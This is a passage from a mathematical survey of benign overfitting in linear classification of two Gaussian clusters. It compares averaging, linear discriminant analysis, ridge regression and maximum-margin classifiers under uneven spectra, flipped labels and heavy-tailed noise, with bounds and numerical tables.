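As in the idealised calculation, the mean of ξᵀΣξ is ‖Σ‖_F²/n. A standard inequality for such sums shows that, except with probability of order δ, it is at most a constant times (‖Σ‖_F² + ‖Σ‖²·ln(1/δ))/n. For any μ and Σ, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn) that

risk ≤ C·exp(−c·‖μ‖⁴ / (‖μ‖_Σ² + (‖Σ‖_F² + ‖Σ‖²·ln(1/δ))/n)).

To get the worst-case bound, Minsker and colleagues set ln(1/δ) to a multiple of nΔ². The extra term in the denominator is then of order Δ²·‖Σ‖², which is no larger than the allowance for noise along the signal. This choice also makes the probability of failure no larger than the risk bound.

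The journal version adds a lower bound for the averaging classifier. If n and ρ are large enough, its expected risk for every single μ is at least

C′·exp(−c′·‖μ‖⁴ / (‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F²/n)).

So the formula describes the averaging classifier for easy directions as well as hard ones.

### The transition at α = 1/2 holds for every classifier

For a power-law spectrum, ‖Σ‖ is 1 and ρ equals ‖Σ‖_F², so the minimax threshold for ‖μ‖ is the larger of 1 and (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4). The maximum-margin classifier has the same threshold, with the same change at α = 1/2. In this worst-case sense, no classifier has a threshold of a lower order or a transition at a different exponent.

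Fitting every label is therefore not what makes the threshold grow. When tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ is at least a large multiple of n, Minsker and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolator matches the minimax bound up to constants and an added e^(−cn). The 2021 bound of Cao and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for the maximum-margin classifier. Substituting ‖μ‖² = Δ²·‖Σ‖ and the largest possible ‖μ‖_Σ turns its exponent into a constant times

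Δ⁴ / (Δ² + ρ/n + 1).

The final 1 comes from the operator-norm term and hardly matters once Δ is above 1. This comparison still needs the theorem's trace conditions.

Labels do not lower the order of the signal threshold. Giraud and Verzelen (2018), in *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means*, studied an algorithm that sorts unlabelled examples into groups. For two Gaussian groups of equal size, the share of examples it misplaces falls exponentially in the smaller of ‖μ‖²/‖Σ‖ and n‖μ‖⁴/‖Σ‖_F², provided this quantity exceeds a constant. This is also the minimax exponent for classification, up to constants.

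### Dividing by the noise can make things worse

Linear discriminant analysis is an obvious candidate for improving on averaging. It replaces μ in the best weight vector Σ⁻¹μ with the average m of the labelled examples, giving w = Σ⁻¹m. In practice the learner also has to estimate Σ. Dobriban and Wager note that the inverse of the estimate becomes unstable when d is of order n. Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, propose learning a simpler, low-rank inverse instead. Minsker and colleagues give the method the true Σ, so any weakness they find cannot come from estimating the covariance.

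Multiplying all the data by Σ^(−1/2) turns the noise covariance into the identity and the mean into Σ^(−1/2)μ. Linear discriminant analysis is just averaging on these rescaled data. Its exponent is therefore of order

s⁴ / (s² + d/n), where s² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

and Minsker and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every μ when d ≥ n.

If μ lies along the noisiest direction, s² equals ‖μ‖²/‖Σ‖. Averaging and linear discriminant analysis then differ only in the second term of the denominator, which is ρ/n for averaging and d/n for linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis amplifies the less noisy directions until all d are equally noisy. Each direction then adds the same error to the estimate of μ, although most of them contain no signal.

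For example, with α = 3/4, 20 examples, a million dimensions and a signal of length 3 along the noisiest direction, averaging has a risk of 0.15%. Linear discriminant analysis has a risk of 48%, even though it uses the true covariance matrix. This is the same risk that averaging has on a flat spectrum.

In low dimensions, the ranking reverses. When d is much smaller than n, the term d/n is negligible and the exponent is of order s², as it is for the best possible classifier. With enough data, averaging approaches the rule w = μ, whose risk is never lower than that of w = Σ⁻¹μ. In the first section's two-dimensional example, with μ halfway between the axes, the risk was 9% for w = μ and 1.3% for w = Σ⁻¹μ.

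### The verdict depends on how one measures the signal

Minsker and colleagues compare problems in the minimax class by the Euclidean length of μ because this measure does not involve the unknown Σ. It also makes the noisiest direction the worst case, where linear discriminant analysis does badly.

Suppose the class instead contains all problems with s² ≥ Δ², where s² measures separation relative to the noise. If Σ is known, rescaling gives every problem in the class a flat spectrum. Linear discriminant analysis is then minimax optimal, and s² must grow faster than 1 + √(d/n). This threshold is the same for every original spectrum, so the transition at α = 1/2 disappears.

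Buna and colleagues use a third measure, the excess risk, which is the amount by which a classifier's risk exceeds the best achievable. Under this measure, fitting every label is no longer optimal. They keep the problem fixed as n grows, bound the length of Σ⁻¹μ, and allow flipped labels. For a power law with α > 1, the minimax excess risk is of order n^(−α/(α+1)). This rate balances two sources of excess risk. Learning the signal along one eigenvector adds about 1/n, and ignoring all eigenvectors with eigenvalues below t adds at most about t. The total from the learned eigenvectors equals t when the number of eigenvalues above t, about t^(−1/α), equals nt.

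Gradient descent on the logistic loss achieves this rate if it stops when the length of w first reaches four times that of Σ⁻¹μ. A learner does not know the length of Σ⁻¹μ, so the result proves that a good stopping time exists without showing how to find it.

By contrast, if s² is of order 1 and d is at least a large multiple of n, every linear classifier that fits all the labels has an excess risk of at least order n/d. With α = 2, n = 1,000 and d = n ln n (about 6,900), the earlier rate is 1% and this one is 14%, up to constants.

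This does not contradict Minsker and colleagues. Their bounds describe how fast the risk vanishes as the signal grows, but do not determine the constants in the exponent. When the signal is fixed, the best achievable risk is a positive constant, and such bounds are too coarse to show an excess of a few percentage points. The power laws also differ, since the rate of Buna and colleagues applies when α is above 1, where the trace conditions for interpolators fail.

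### A calculation for signals in a random direction

A worst-case result leaves open how much knowing Σ would help with a more typical signal. The published bounds give an answer if μ points in a uniformly random direction. The following calculation assumes a power-law spectrum with 0 ≤ α < 1 and d much larger than n. For a random direction,

‖μ‖_Σ² ≈ ‖μ‖²·d^(−α)/(1 − α),

s² ≈ ‖μ‖²·d^α/(1 + α).

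Linear discriminant analysis needs s² to exceed √(d/n), so ‖μ‖² must be well above

d^(1/2−α)/√n.

Averaging needs ‖μ‖² to be well above ‖Σ‖_F/√n, as for the evenly spread signals in the previous section. For α below 1/2, ‖Σ‖_F is of order d^(1/2−α), so this threshold is of the same order as that of linear discriminant analysis. At α = 1/2, the threshold for averaging is larger by a factor of √(ln d). For α above 1/2, it levels off at order 1/√n, while the threshold for linear discriminant analysis keeps falling as d grows.

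The table shows the signal strength ‖μ‖ needed for a risk of 1% with 20 examples. The values come from the formulas for Gaussian noise, with ξᵀΣξ replaced by its mean. The first number in each cell is for averaging and the second is for linear discriminant analysis with the true Σ.

| Exponent | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁶ | d = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 7.4; 7.4 | 23; 23 | 72; 72 |
| α = 1/4 | 2.8; 2.6 | 4.8; 4.5 | 8.6; 8.1 |
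| α = 1/2 | 1.30; 0.91 | 1.41; 0.89 | 1.51; 0.88 |
| α = 3/4 | 0.92; 0.31 | 0.92; 0.17 | 0.92; 0.10 |

At α = 3/4 the averaging classifier's risk varies noticeably between training sets, because most of its noise comes from a few directions. Minsker and colleagues' lower bound for averaging requires a large ρ, so it does not cover this case. The risk still levels off, because adding dimensions cannot remove the noise along the top eigenvector from the output. The average of 20 examples has noise of typical size 1/√20 in that direction, where a new example has variance 1.

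Could some other rule that knows Σ do better than linear discriminant analysis? For a random direction and a weak signal, the best rule divides the average by the square of each eigenvalue instead of the eigenvalue itself. The squared ratio of signal to noise in its output is then about

n‖μ‖⁴·d^(2α−1)/(1 + 2α).

For linear discriminant analysis, (1 + α)² replaces 1 + 2α. The two differ by a factor of less than 4/3 when α is below 1, so the order of the threshold is the best possible for a random direction.

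When α is below 1/2, no classifier can avoid the threshold's growth with d, whether μ points in the worst direction or a random one. When α is above 1/2 and μ lies along the noisiest direction, no classifier can avoid the floor of order 1. If μ instead points in a random direction, the threshold levels off because the classifier ignores Σ. In that case, the ‖μ‖ required by a rule that knows Σ scales as d^(1/4−α/2) on both sides of 1/2, so it grows with d below 1/2 and shrinks above it. A learner with far fewer examples than dimensions usually cannot obtain this advantage from the training set, because nearly perpendicular noise vectors do not reveal which directions have little noise.

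## Spectra with a few large eigenvalues, and the effect of a ridge penalty

The 2021 risk bound of Cao and colleagues requires tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ to be well above n, and a single large eigenvalue can violate this condition. If a million dimensions each have variance 1, raising one variance to 100,000 lowers this ratio from a million to about 11.

Real spectra are often this uneven. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) cites power-law spectra in language models, vision models and the visual cortex of mice, with much of the variance in a few directions. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) fits an exponent of 1.29 to the first 100 eigenvalues of the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the last layers of three trained networks, the exponent was between 1.40 and 1.53. For an exact power law with exponent 1.29,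 tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ is at most about 4 in any number of dimensions. These measurements pool all classes, so some of the large eigenvalues may reflect differences between classes rather than noise within them.

Existing results still don't cover a pure power law that steep, because its tail is too light. But two papers from 2025, one by Minsker and colleagues and the other by Tsigler and colleagues, cover spectra with a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones.

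### Between interpolation and averaging

Both papers study ridge regression on the labels, which adds a penalty τ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors. The solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y.

The family is essentially Dobriban and Wager's regularised discriminant analysis. It includes the minimum-norm interpolator at τ = 0 and approaches the averaging classifier as τ becomes large. The numerical risks below come from their limiting formula, except where noted.

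A large eigenvalue hurts averaging much more than interpolation. In averaging, the estimation error along the eigenvector vᵢ adds λᵢ²/n to the variance of the output, which is its share of ‖Σ‖_F²/n. An interpolator cannot put as much weight on a noisy direction as averaging does, because its outputs on the training examples would then vary widely when they all have to equal the labels. Let Λ be the penalty plus the sum of the tail eigenvalues. Relative to averaging, ridge regression shrinks the weight on vᵢ by a factor of about (Λ/n)/(λᵢ + Λ/n). The contribution to the output variance becomes

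(1/n)·(λᵢ·(Λ/n) / (λᵢ + Λ/n))²,

which is less than (Λ/n)²/n however large λᵢ is.

### A bound with truncated eigenvalues

The main theorem of Minsker and colleagues on ridge regression turns this effect into a risk bound. They compute the cut-off index k* as in regression, except that the penalty τ is added to the sum of the tail eigenvalues. The theorem requires k* ≤ n/2, and at most a fifth of ‖μ‖² may lie along the first k* eigenvectors. A random direction easily meets the second requirement when d is much larger than k*. At a fixed confidence level and for large n,

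risk ≤ C·exp(−c·n‖μ‖⁴ / (n(1 + k*)·‖μ‖_Σ² + F²)),

F² = k*·λ_{k*}² + λ_{k*+1}² + λ_{k*+2}² + … .

F² is the squared Frobenius norm of Σ after each of the first k* eigenvalues is reduced to the smallest of them. For the averaging classifier, the corresponding term is the full ‖Σ‖_F². A larger ridge penalty lowers k*, so fewer eigenvalues are reduced and F² grows.

Minsker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a spectrum whose first r eigenvalues are 1 + 2^(r−i)·m and whose other eigenvalues are all 1. With 100 examples, 10,000 dimensions, r = 10 and m = 100, the large eigenvalues range from 101 to 51,201, each roughly double the next, and tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ is only 2.2. If the constant in the definition of k* is 4, the interpolator has k* = 10.

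| | Averaging classifier | Minimum-norm interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius term | 3.5 billion | 112,000 |
| Signal strength at which ‖μ‖⁴ equals this term divided by n | 77 | 5.8 |
| Risk at ‖μ‖ = 10, random direction | 49% | 0.2% |

The paper ends the example by placing μ along the noisiest direction. All of the signal then lies along the first k* eigenvectors, a case the theorem's assumptions exclude. Averaging is also hard to improve on in that direction. No classifier can succeed there unless ‖μ‖² is well above ‖Σ‖, and averaging already succeeds at that order because ‖Σ‖_F/√n is smaller than ‖Σ‖. Interpolation has an advantage when the signal lies mostly outside the ten noisy directions.

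If the first k* eigenvalues are all equal, reducing them to the smallest of the k* changes nothing, so F² equals ‖Σ‖_F². The theorem then shows no advantage for interpolation, even where one exists, as it does in the paper's simulations.

### Simulations with four penalties

Minsker and colleagues simulated 30 examples in 500 dimensions, with Gaussian noise and a random signal direction, and repeated this 1,000 times at each signal strength. They compared interpolation, averaging and two intermediate ridge penalties (τ = 15 and τ = 90 in this report's notation).

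In the first spectrum, the eigenvalues fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.002. Here tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ is about 250, well above n, so k* = 0. All four classifiers performed about equally well, as the theory predicts. The second spectrum had three eigenvalues of 1 and 497 of 0.01, which gives k* = 3, and interpolation did best. The limiting formula gives a rough size for the effect at ‖μ‖ = 0.5.

| Penalty τ | Risk on the second spectrum |
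|---|---|
| 0 (interpolation) | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 90 | 16% |
| infinite (averaging) | 22% |

The shrinkage factor explains this pattern. For the interpolator, Λ/n is 0.17, so each large eigenvalue contributes less than 0.17²/n to the output variance, compared with 1/n in averaging. F² does not explain the pattern, because it equals ‖Σ‖_F² when the three large eigenvalues are equal, as they are here.

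### Training data with extra noise

The same mechanism protects the interpolator when the training data are noisier than the test data. Suppose the noise covariance is the identity, but an adversary adds independent noise, of any variance, to up to n/4 coordinates of the training examples and leaves the test examples clean. Minsker and colleagues prove that if ‖μ‖² is at least d/n and at most a fifth of it lies in the corrupted coordinates, the interpolator satisfies the same worst-case bound as with clean training data, up to constants and an added e^(−cn).

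Averaging has no such protection. If the adversary adds variance n to n/4 coordinates, its risk stays above a positive constant for every signal with ‖μ‖² ≤ √n. That constant can be small, since at ‖μ‖² = √n the signal in the output is almost twice the noise, which gives a risk slightly above 2%. A larger added variance pushes the risk towards 50%. The paper proves the same lower bound for linear discriminant analysis, which reduces to averaging when it uses the clean covariance.

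The experiment set the training variance to 1,000 in half as many coordinates as there were examples, which is twice as many as the theorem allows. Averaging failed to predict new labels correctly, but interpolation and ridge regression with a small penalty still classified well. If we extend the limiting formula to cases where the training and test covariances differ, then with 30 examples, 500 dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 4, averaging has a risk of about 24% and interpolation about 1%. Averaging on clean data would have a risk of 0.3%.

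This robustness requires the added noise to be independent across examples and confined to a few coordinates, and it assumes that every label is correct.

### Correcting for the covariance in a few directions

The bound with F² treats the noisy directions only as a nuisance. Tsigler and colleagues show that the interpolator can also use the signal there, and that it does so almost as well as a classifier that knows Σ. They set aside the k largest eigenvalues and impose the same condition on the tail as in the discussion of power laws near α = 1, with Λ in place of the tail's sum. When all labels are correct, the ridge solution then performs like the sum of two vectors,

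Qᵀ(QQᵀ + τI)⁻¹y + (Σ + ΛI/n)⁻¹μ.

The first vector is noise, since it does not depend on μ and is equally likely to point either way. The second is a regularised version of Σ⁻¹μ, the weight vector with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. (The paper's introduction says that Σ⁻¹μ "minimizes" this ratio, but it should say "maximizes".) Along the first k* eigenvectors, where λᵢ is much larger than Λ/n, the second vector has component μᵢ/λᵢ, as the best classifier does. In the remaining directions, λᵢ is small next to Λ/n, so the component is about nμᵢ/Λ, a multiple of μᵢ with no correction for the covariance.

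For the interpolator, the second vector comes from the geometry of the data. Multiplying each example by its label gives the n points μ + yᵢqᵢ. The interpolator outputs 1 on all of them, so it is perpendicular to the flat surface through them and points from the origin to the nearest point of that surface. Changing μ shifts the surface without tilting it, so the part of μ parallel to the surface has no effect. The part perpendicular to all the noise vectors adds directly to the nearest point, and a third part, along the solution for μ = 0, only rescales the noise term. In a direction with large variance, the noise vectors span almost all of the signal, so only a fraction of about (Λ/n)/(λᵢ + Λ/n) remains perpendicular to them.

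The remaining vector makes up the bias in regression, where the tail signal is lost, but it helps in classification. The classification risk can be arbitrarily small even when μ lies entirely in the tail, because every training example contains a full copy of μ.

### Three signal regimes

Three quantities describe the result. Write μᵢ for the component of μ along vᵢ. Up to constants,

N = sum of μᵢ² / (λᵢ + Λ/n),

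B = sum of λᵢμᵢ² / (λᵢ + Λ/n)²,

V = (1/n) · sum of λᵢ² / (λᵢ + Λ/n)².

N is the signal in the output, B is the output variance due to the learned signal vector, and V is the output variance due to the noise vector. V is also the variance from regression, k*/n + n/R_{k*}.

Tsigler and colleagues bound the ratio wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw), which determines the risk, from both sides. If N is larger than a constant times √(B/n), the ratio is with high probability at least a constant times

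N / (√V + √B).

The upper bound has the same form but holds only with some constant probability. It also assumes that the tail coordinates are symmetric and independent of the others. The proof multiplies the tail coordinates and the labels by random signs, which leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. With probability at least 1/4, the signs make the problematic cross terms in wᵀΣw non-negative, so the proof can drop them. Together, the two bounds determine the order of one quantile of the ratio.

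As ‖μ‖ grows with its direction fixed, N grows like ‖μ‖², √B grows like ‖μ‖, and V stays the same. This produces three regimes:

- If N is below √(B/n), the noise vector dominates even the sign of wᵀμ. The classifier is worse than a coin flip with substantial probability.
- Once N exceeds √(B/n), the signal vector determines the sign of wᵀμ, but the noise vector still accounts for most of the output variance. The ratio is about N/√V and grows like ‖μ‖².
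- When B exceeds V, the signal vector dominates both, and the ratio is about N/√B, which grows like ‖μ‖. Only here does the classifier get the full benefit of the correction for the covariance.

For a flat spectrum with 100 examples in a million dimensions, the middle regime runs from a signal strength of about 0.1 to about 100. It begins well below the strength at which the classifier becomes useful, since the ratio reaches 1 only at ‖μ‖ = 10, the signal threshold (d/n)^(1/4).

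### Why a larger penalty rarely helps

A penalty raises Λ, which has two opposite effects. It moves the signal vector away from Σ⁻¹μ, so N/√B can only fall. It also weakens the noise vector relative to the signal vector, which could help when V dominates. Tsigler and colleagues prove that the second effect cannot achieve much. If the tail already satisfies their condition at a penalty τ, then for every larger penalty τ′,

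ratio(τ′) ≤ c·(1 + ratio(τ)),

where "ratio" stands for the quantile of wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw) above. No increase in the penalty can turn a mediocre classifier into an excellent one.

If the tail is too light at τ = 0, the theorem may not apply without some penalty. The constant c also allows improvements that matter in practice, since doubling the ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 16% to 2.3%. Wang and Thrampoulidis concluded from their bound and from simulations that a larger penalty always reduces the error when no eigenvalue dominates. This finding is compatible with the theorem if the improvement is never more than a constant factor.

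The penalty hardly matters for some signals. If μ is strong and lies along a single eigenvector, the factor λᵢ + Λ/n cancels from N/√B, leaving |μᵢ|/√λᵢ at any penalty. If a strong μ lies entirely in the tail, N/√B is also independent of the penalty, up to constants.

When μ is spread over several noisy directions, a large penalty does harm because it undoes the correction for the covariance. We can show this by scaling up the two-dimensional example from the first section and adding a tail. Two directions have variances 900 and 100, and 10,000 more have variance 0.01. The mean μ has length 30 and lies halfway between the two noisy directions, and there are 100 examples. The same type of limiting formula, applied to this fixed μ, gives the following risks.

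| Penalty τ | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% |
| infinite (averaging) | 9.2% |

The best achievable risk is 1.3%, so the interpolator nearly matches a classifier that knows both μ and Σ. The penalty starts to raise the risk when Λ/n becomes comparable to the large eigenvalues. Within the first k directions, losing the correction can reduce the ratio by a factor of at most (λ₁ + λ_k)/(2√(λ₁λ_k)). The worst case is a signal split equally between the noisiest and least noisy of these directions, as in this example, where the factor is 1.67.

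A penalty can also raise the risk by shrinking the tail's contribution to N while barely reducing the noise from high-variance directions. Again take 100 examples and 10,000 tail directions with variance 0.01, and add one noisy direction with variance 10,000. Let μ have a component of 100 along the noisy direction and a tail component of squared length 10. At τ = 0, Λ/n is 1. The tail then contributes about 10 to N and the noisy direction about 1, but nearly all of the output noise comes from the noisy direction. The ratio is about 10, and the risk is practically zero. A penalty of 900 raises Λ/n to 10 and cuts the tail's contribution to N to 1, while the noise from the noisy direction hardly changes. The ratio drops to 2 and the risk rises to 2.3%. This happens only when the large eigenvalues are far above those of the tail.

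If less regularisation is better, even τ = 0 can be too much, because the tail of the spectrum also acts as a penalty. A negative τ cancels part of that penalty. Tsigler and colleagues construct two Gaussian examples, one for each kind of harm, in which the optimal τ is negative. These results assume correct labels, but a penalty can be useful when some labels are flipped.

### Comparison with the 2021 bound

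With k = 0, the lower bound of Tsigler and colleagues implies the 2021 bound for the minimum-norm interpolator under weaker conditions. The trace only has to exceed a multiple of n‖Σ‖ + √n·‖Σ‖_F, and ‖μ‖_Σ has no upper limit. The squared ratio is then at least of order

n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F² + t²·‖Σ‖²),

except with a probability of order e^(−t²/2), for t up to a constant times √n. The 2021 bound has n‖Σ‖² as its last term, which corresponds to the extreme choice t = √n. At any fixed confidence level, ‖Σ‖_F² absorbs the new term, in agreement with the sharper version of the 2021 theorem worked out earlier. The theorem of Minsker and colleagues leads to the same conclusion when k* = 0.

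The conditions of Cao and colleagues force k* to be zero, so their analysis could not reveal the correction for the covariance. Wang and Thrampoulidis allowed one large eigenvalue but placed μ along a different eigenvector. No correction is needed in that case because Σ⁻¹μ and μ point in the same direction.

### The loss behind the maximum margin

Bounds for ridge regression apply to the maximum-margin classifier only when every training example is a support vector. Minsker and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this that allow k* to be above zero but still restrict k*, the tail eigenvalues and ‖μ‖_Σ. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, analysed the maximum-margin classifier without requiring every example to be a support vector, for inputs that join a low-dimensional part to a high-dimensional one.

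The first k coordinates of each example and its label have a fixed joint distribution, which can take almost any form. The other d − k coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/(d − k) each, so the noise part of an example has length close to 1. As the number of examples n and the dimension d grow, n³·ln(d)/d must tend to zero. With 100 examples, n³·ln(d) is smaller than d only when d exceeds about 17 million.

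Suppose the noise parts are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, and write zᵢ for the first k coordinates of example i. If v is the weight vector on those coordinates, example i already has margin yᵢ·vᵀzᵢ. When this is at least 1, the noise coordinates can contribute nothing. When it is smaller, they have to supply the shortfall, 1 − yᵢ·vᵀzᵢ, which adds its square to the squared length of the weight vector. The maximum-margin classifier therefore minimises

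‖v‖² + sum over i of max(0, 1 − yᵢ·vᵀzᵢ)².

After division by n, the first term vanishes and the rest approaches the expected squared hinge loss, E[max(0, 1 − y·vᵀz)²]. Shamir proves that v minimises this expected loss in the limit, provided the minimisers on the training data stay bounded. Shamir also proves that the noise coordinates have no effect on new predictions. Gradient descent on the logistic loss therefore minimises the expected squared hinge loss, in the limit, over the coordinates that do affect predictions.

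For the minimum-norm interpolator, deviations above and below the target both count, so the corresponding loss is the squared error. If the first k coordinates form two Gaussian clusters with centres ±μ and covariance Σ, the squared error and the squared hinge loss both lead to the direction Σ⁻¹μ. For the squared error, this follows from the least-squares formula. The squared hinge loss is a convex function of the output, so for a fixed vᵀμ its average increases with the output variance vᵀΣv, and the v that minimises this variance points along Σ⁻¹μ. In this model, the maximum-margin classifier therefore corrects for the covariance in the same way as the ridge solution of Tsigler and colleagues.

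For other distributions, minimising the squared hinge loss does not guarantee a small risk. Suppose a single feature equals y in 90% of cases and −100y in the other 10%. The feature has the wrong sign only 10% of the time, but the rare large values dominate the loss. The weight that minimises the loss is about −0.009, and because it is negative, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time. Shamir also constructs distributions for which minimising this loss gives a useless classifier.

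However, if the clean labels are linearly separable with a positive margin and the first k coordinates are bounded, there is a positive flip rate, which depends on the distribution, below which the limiting classifier predicts all clean labels correctly. Shamir extends this to any flip rate below 1/2 when the clean labels are separable with a margin and, given the label, the component along one direction is independent of the rest, which is symmetric about zero.

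## Wrong labels and heavy-tailed data, 2021 to 2025

Most of the bounds so far for two clusters with uneven spectra assume that every training label is correct. Suppose instead that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A classifier that fits every training label then also fits the wrong ones. The labels of new examples are wrong with the same probability, so a classifier that misses the true class with probability e has risk η + (1 − 2η)·e. Overfitting is benign if this risk approaches η.

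### Why fitting wrong labels turns the weights away from μ

To calculate the effect of the wrong labels, we again assume that the noise vectors are perpendicular to each other and to μ, and that each has squared length tr(Σ). Let s = wᵀμ be the output at the class centre. The interpolator's output on each example, multiplied by the observed label, must equal 1. For a correctly labelled example, the class mean contributes s to this product, so the noise must contribute 1 − s. For an example with a flipped label, the mean contributes −s, so the noise must contribute 1 + s.

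Producing an output a through one noise vector adds a²/tr(Σ) to the squared length of w, and producing s through μ adds s²/‖μ‖². With a share η of the labels flipped, the total is

‖w‖² = s²/‖μ‖² + (n/tr(Σ))·((1 − η)(1 − s)² + η(1 + s)²).

The shortest w has

s = (1 − 2η)·r/(1 + r), where r = n‖μ‖²/tr(Σ).

As the signal grows, s approaches 1 − 2η. The part of w along μ has length s/‖μ‖, which shrinks to zero. The squared length of the noise part levels off at 4η(1 − η)n/tr(Σ), because no single value of s fits both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples. So w becomes almost perpendicular to μ. If all the labels are correct, s approaches 1, the noise part becomes very small, and w turns towards μ.

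Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. Once each example is multiplied by its observed label, the correctly labelled examples form a cloud around μ and the mislabelled ones form a cloud around −μ. All of them have to lie on the hyperplane where the output is 1. As the clouds move apart, only a hyperplane nearly parallel to μ can pass through both, so w, which is perpendicular to the hyperplane, must be nearly perpendicular to μ.

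The table shows the size of the effect for the minimum-norm interpolator with 1,000 examples and a flat spectrum in 10,000 dimensions. The values come from limiting formulas for Gaussian noise, and errors are measured against the true class.

| Signal strength ‖μ‖ | Angle to μ, no flips | Error, no flips | Angle to μ, 20% flipped | Error, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73° | 39% | 80° | 43% |
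| 3 | 49° | 2.5% | 72° | 17% |
| 10 | 25° | practically 0 | 78° | 2.3% |
| 100 | 19° | practically 0 | 89° | 1.2% |

With flipped labels, the angle between w and μ first falls as μ gets longer, then climbs back towards 90°. The error doesn't rise, because μ lengthens as fast as w turns away from it, which keeps the output at the class centre near 1 − 2η. But the error stops falling at about 1.2%, however strong the signal.

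### The bound of January 2025

Dividing ‖w‖² by s² gives

‖w‖²/s² = (1/(1 − 2η)²)·(4η(1 − η)·n/tr(Σ) + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier behaves this way for real, slightly overlapping noise. Up to a factor that depends on how much the lengths of the noise vectors vary, their bound is

risk ≤ η + (c·‖Σ‖/(1 − 2η)²)·(ηn/tr(Σ) + 1/‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

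The behaviour changes when ‖μ‖² is of order tr(Σ)/n. Below that, the last term is the largest, and the bound is the same as for correct labels apart from the factor in η. Above it, the bound soon levels off at the term ηn/tr(Σ), which does not depend on μ. If η is very small, 1/‖μ‖² dominates first, until ‖μ‖² reaches about tr(Σ)/(ηn). In the table, tr(Σ)/n is 10, so the change comes at a signal strength ‖μ‖ of about 3, and the bound levels off at about 7.

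This change did not appear in earlier work because the theorems did not cover the values of ‖μ‖² where it occurs. Chatterji and Long's 2020 bound and a theorem by Wang and Thrampoulidis for flat Gaussian noise both allow flipped labels, but only when ‖μ‖² is below the order of tr(Σ)/n.

Flipped labels make one part of the proof easier. An example is a support vector if the output its noise has to supply is positive. With correct labels, this amount, 1 − s, shrinks to zero as the signal grows, and small overlaps can then make it negative, which is why earlier theorems put an upper limit on ‖μ‖_Σ. With flipped labels, 1 − s never falls below 2η. One version of Hashimoto and colleagues' theorem therefore has no upper limit on the signal, and every training example remains a support vector however far apart the classes are. The theorem's conditions get stricter as η gets smaller because the lower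 bound of 2η shrinks, so the trace has to exceed a quantity proportional to 1/η.

### Lower bounds

An upper bound might level off only because the proof is loose, so Hashimoto and colleagues also prove two results that bound the risk from above and below.

One of them assumes that the direction of a noise vector is independent of its length and that the directions are spread fairly evenly. More exactly, their density on the unit sphere has to stay between two positive constants times the uniform density. Under the conditions of the upper bound, the excess of the risk over η then lies between constant multiples of

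((1 − 2η)/2)·P(‖q‖·|v₁| > 1/ζ).

Here v₁ is one coordinate of a uniformly random unit vector and is independent of ‖q‖. Up to constants, ζ² is the bracketed expression in the upper bound divided by (1 − 2η)². The same three terms appear in both the upper and lower bounds, so the levelling off is real and not an artefact of the upper bound.

The other result takes Gaussian noise multiplied by a random scale and allows uneven eigenvalues, but the gap between its two sides grows with λ₁/λ_d. If η is fixed, all eigenvalues stay between two positive constants, the scale is bounded, and d grows faster than n², then the risk tends to η when ‖μ‖ grows faster than (d/n)^(1/4). The risk stays away from η when ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller. Because d grows faster than n², n/d tends to zero, so the floor vanishes too and the threshold is the same as for correct labels.

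Both results are sharp only for nearly flat spectra, where ‖Σ‖·tr(Σ) and ‖Σ‖_F² have the same order. The lower bounds therefore don't determine which of the two belongs in the formula.

### Correct labels and very strong signals

For η = 0, Hashimoto and colleagues obtain

risk ≤ c·‖Σ‖·(1/‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

The bound still changes behaviour at ‖μ‖² = tr(Σ)/n, but only mildly. It falls like 1/‖μ‖⁴ below that value and like 1/‖μ‖² above it, and it never levels off.

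For very strong signals, the geometric argument given earlier for steep power laws applies instead, and the risk is at most a constant times ‖Σ‖/‖μ‖². That argument fails if even one label is wrong, because the classifier in direction μ puts the mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary for its label.

### Noise with only a few moments

All earlier theorems for two clusters assumed sub-Gaussian noise, and most also relied on noise vectors of nearly equal length. Hashimoto and colleagues drop both assumptions. Their noise vector is

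q = g·Σ^(1/2)u.

The components of u are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of some order above 2. The positive random scale g is independent of u and has mean square 1. It can vary widely between examples, but E[g^(−b)] must be finite for some b above 2, so g is rarely very close to zero.

The proof requires the noise vectors to be nearly perpendicular, but not equally long. An output a supplied by the noise of example i adds a²/‖qᵢ‖² to the squared length of the weight vector, so the noise lengths enter mainly through the sum of 1/‖qᵢ‖² over the training set, which is about n·E[g⁻²]/tr(Σ). Dividing each noise vector and its label by the vector's length leaves the quadratic forms in the proof unchanged. The remaining step is to show that the Gram matrix of the resulting unit vectors is close to the identity.

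The bound above omits the factor E[g⁻²], which multiplies n in the first and third terms and is always at least 1. Varying the noise lengths therefore raises the error floor for strong signals and lowers the error for weak ones. The lower error for weak signals makes sense because the interpolator gives less weight to examples with longer noise vectors.

Heavy tails have two costs. The risk bound is no longer exponential, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees only that the error against the true class is at most

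wᵀΣw / (2·(wᵀμ)²).

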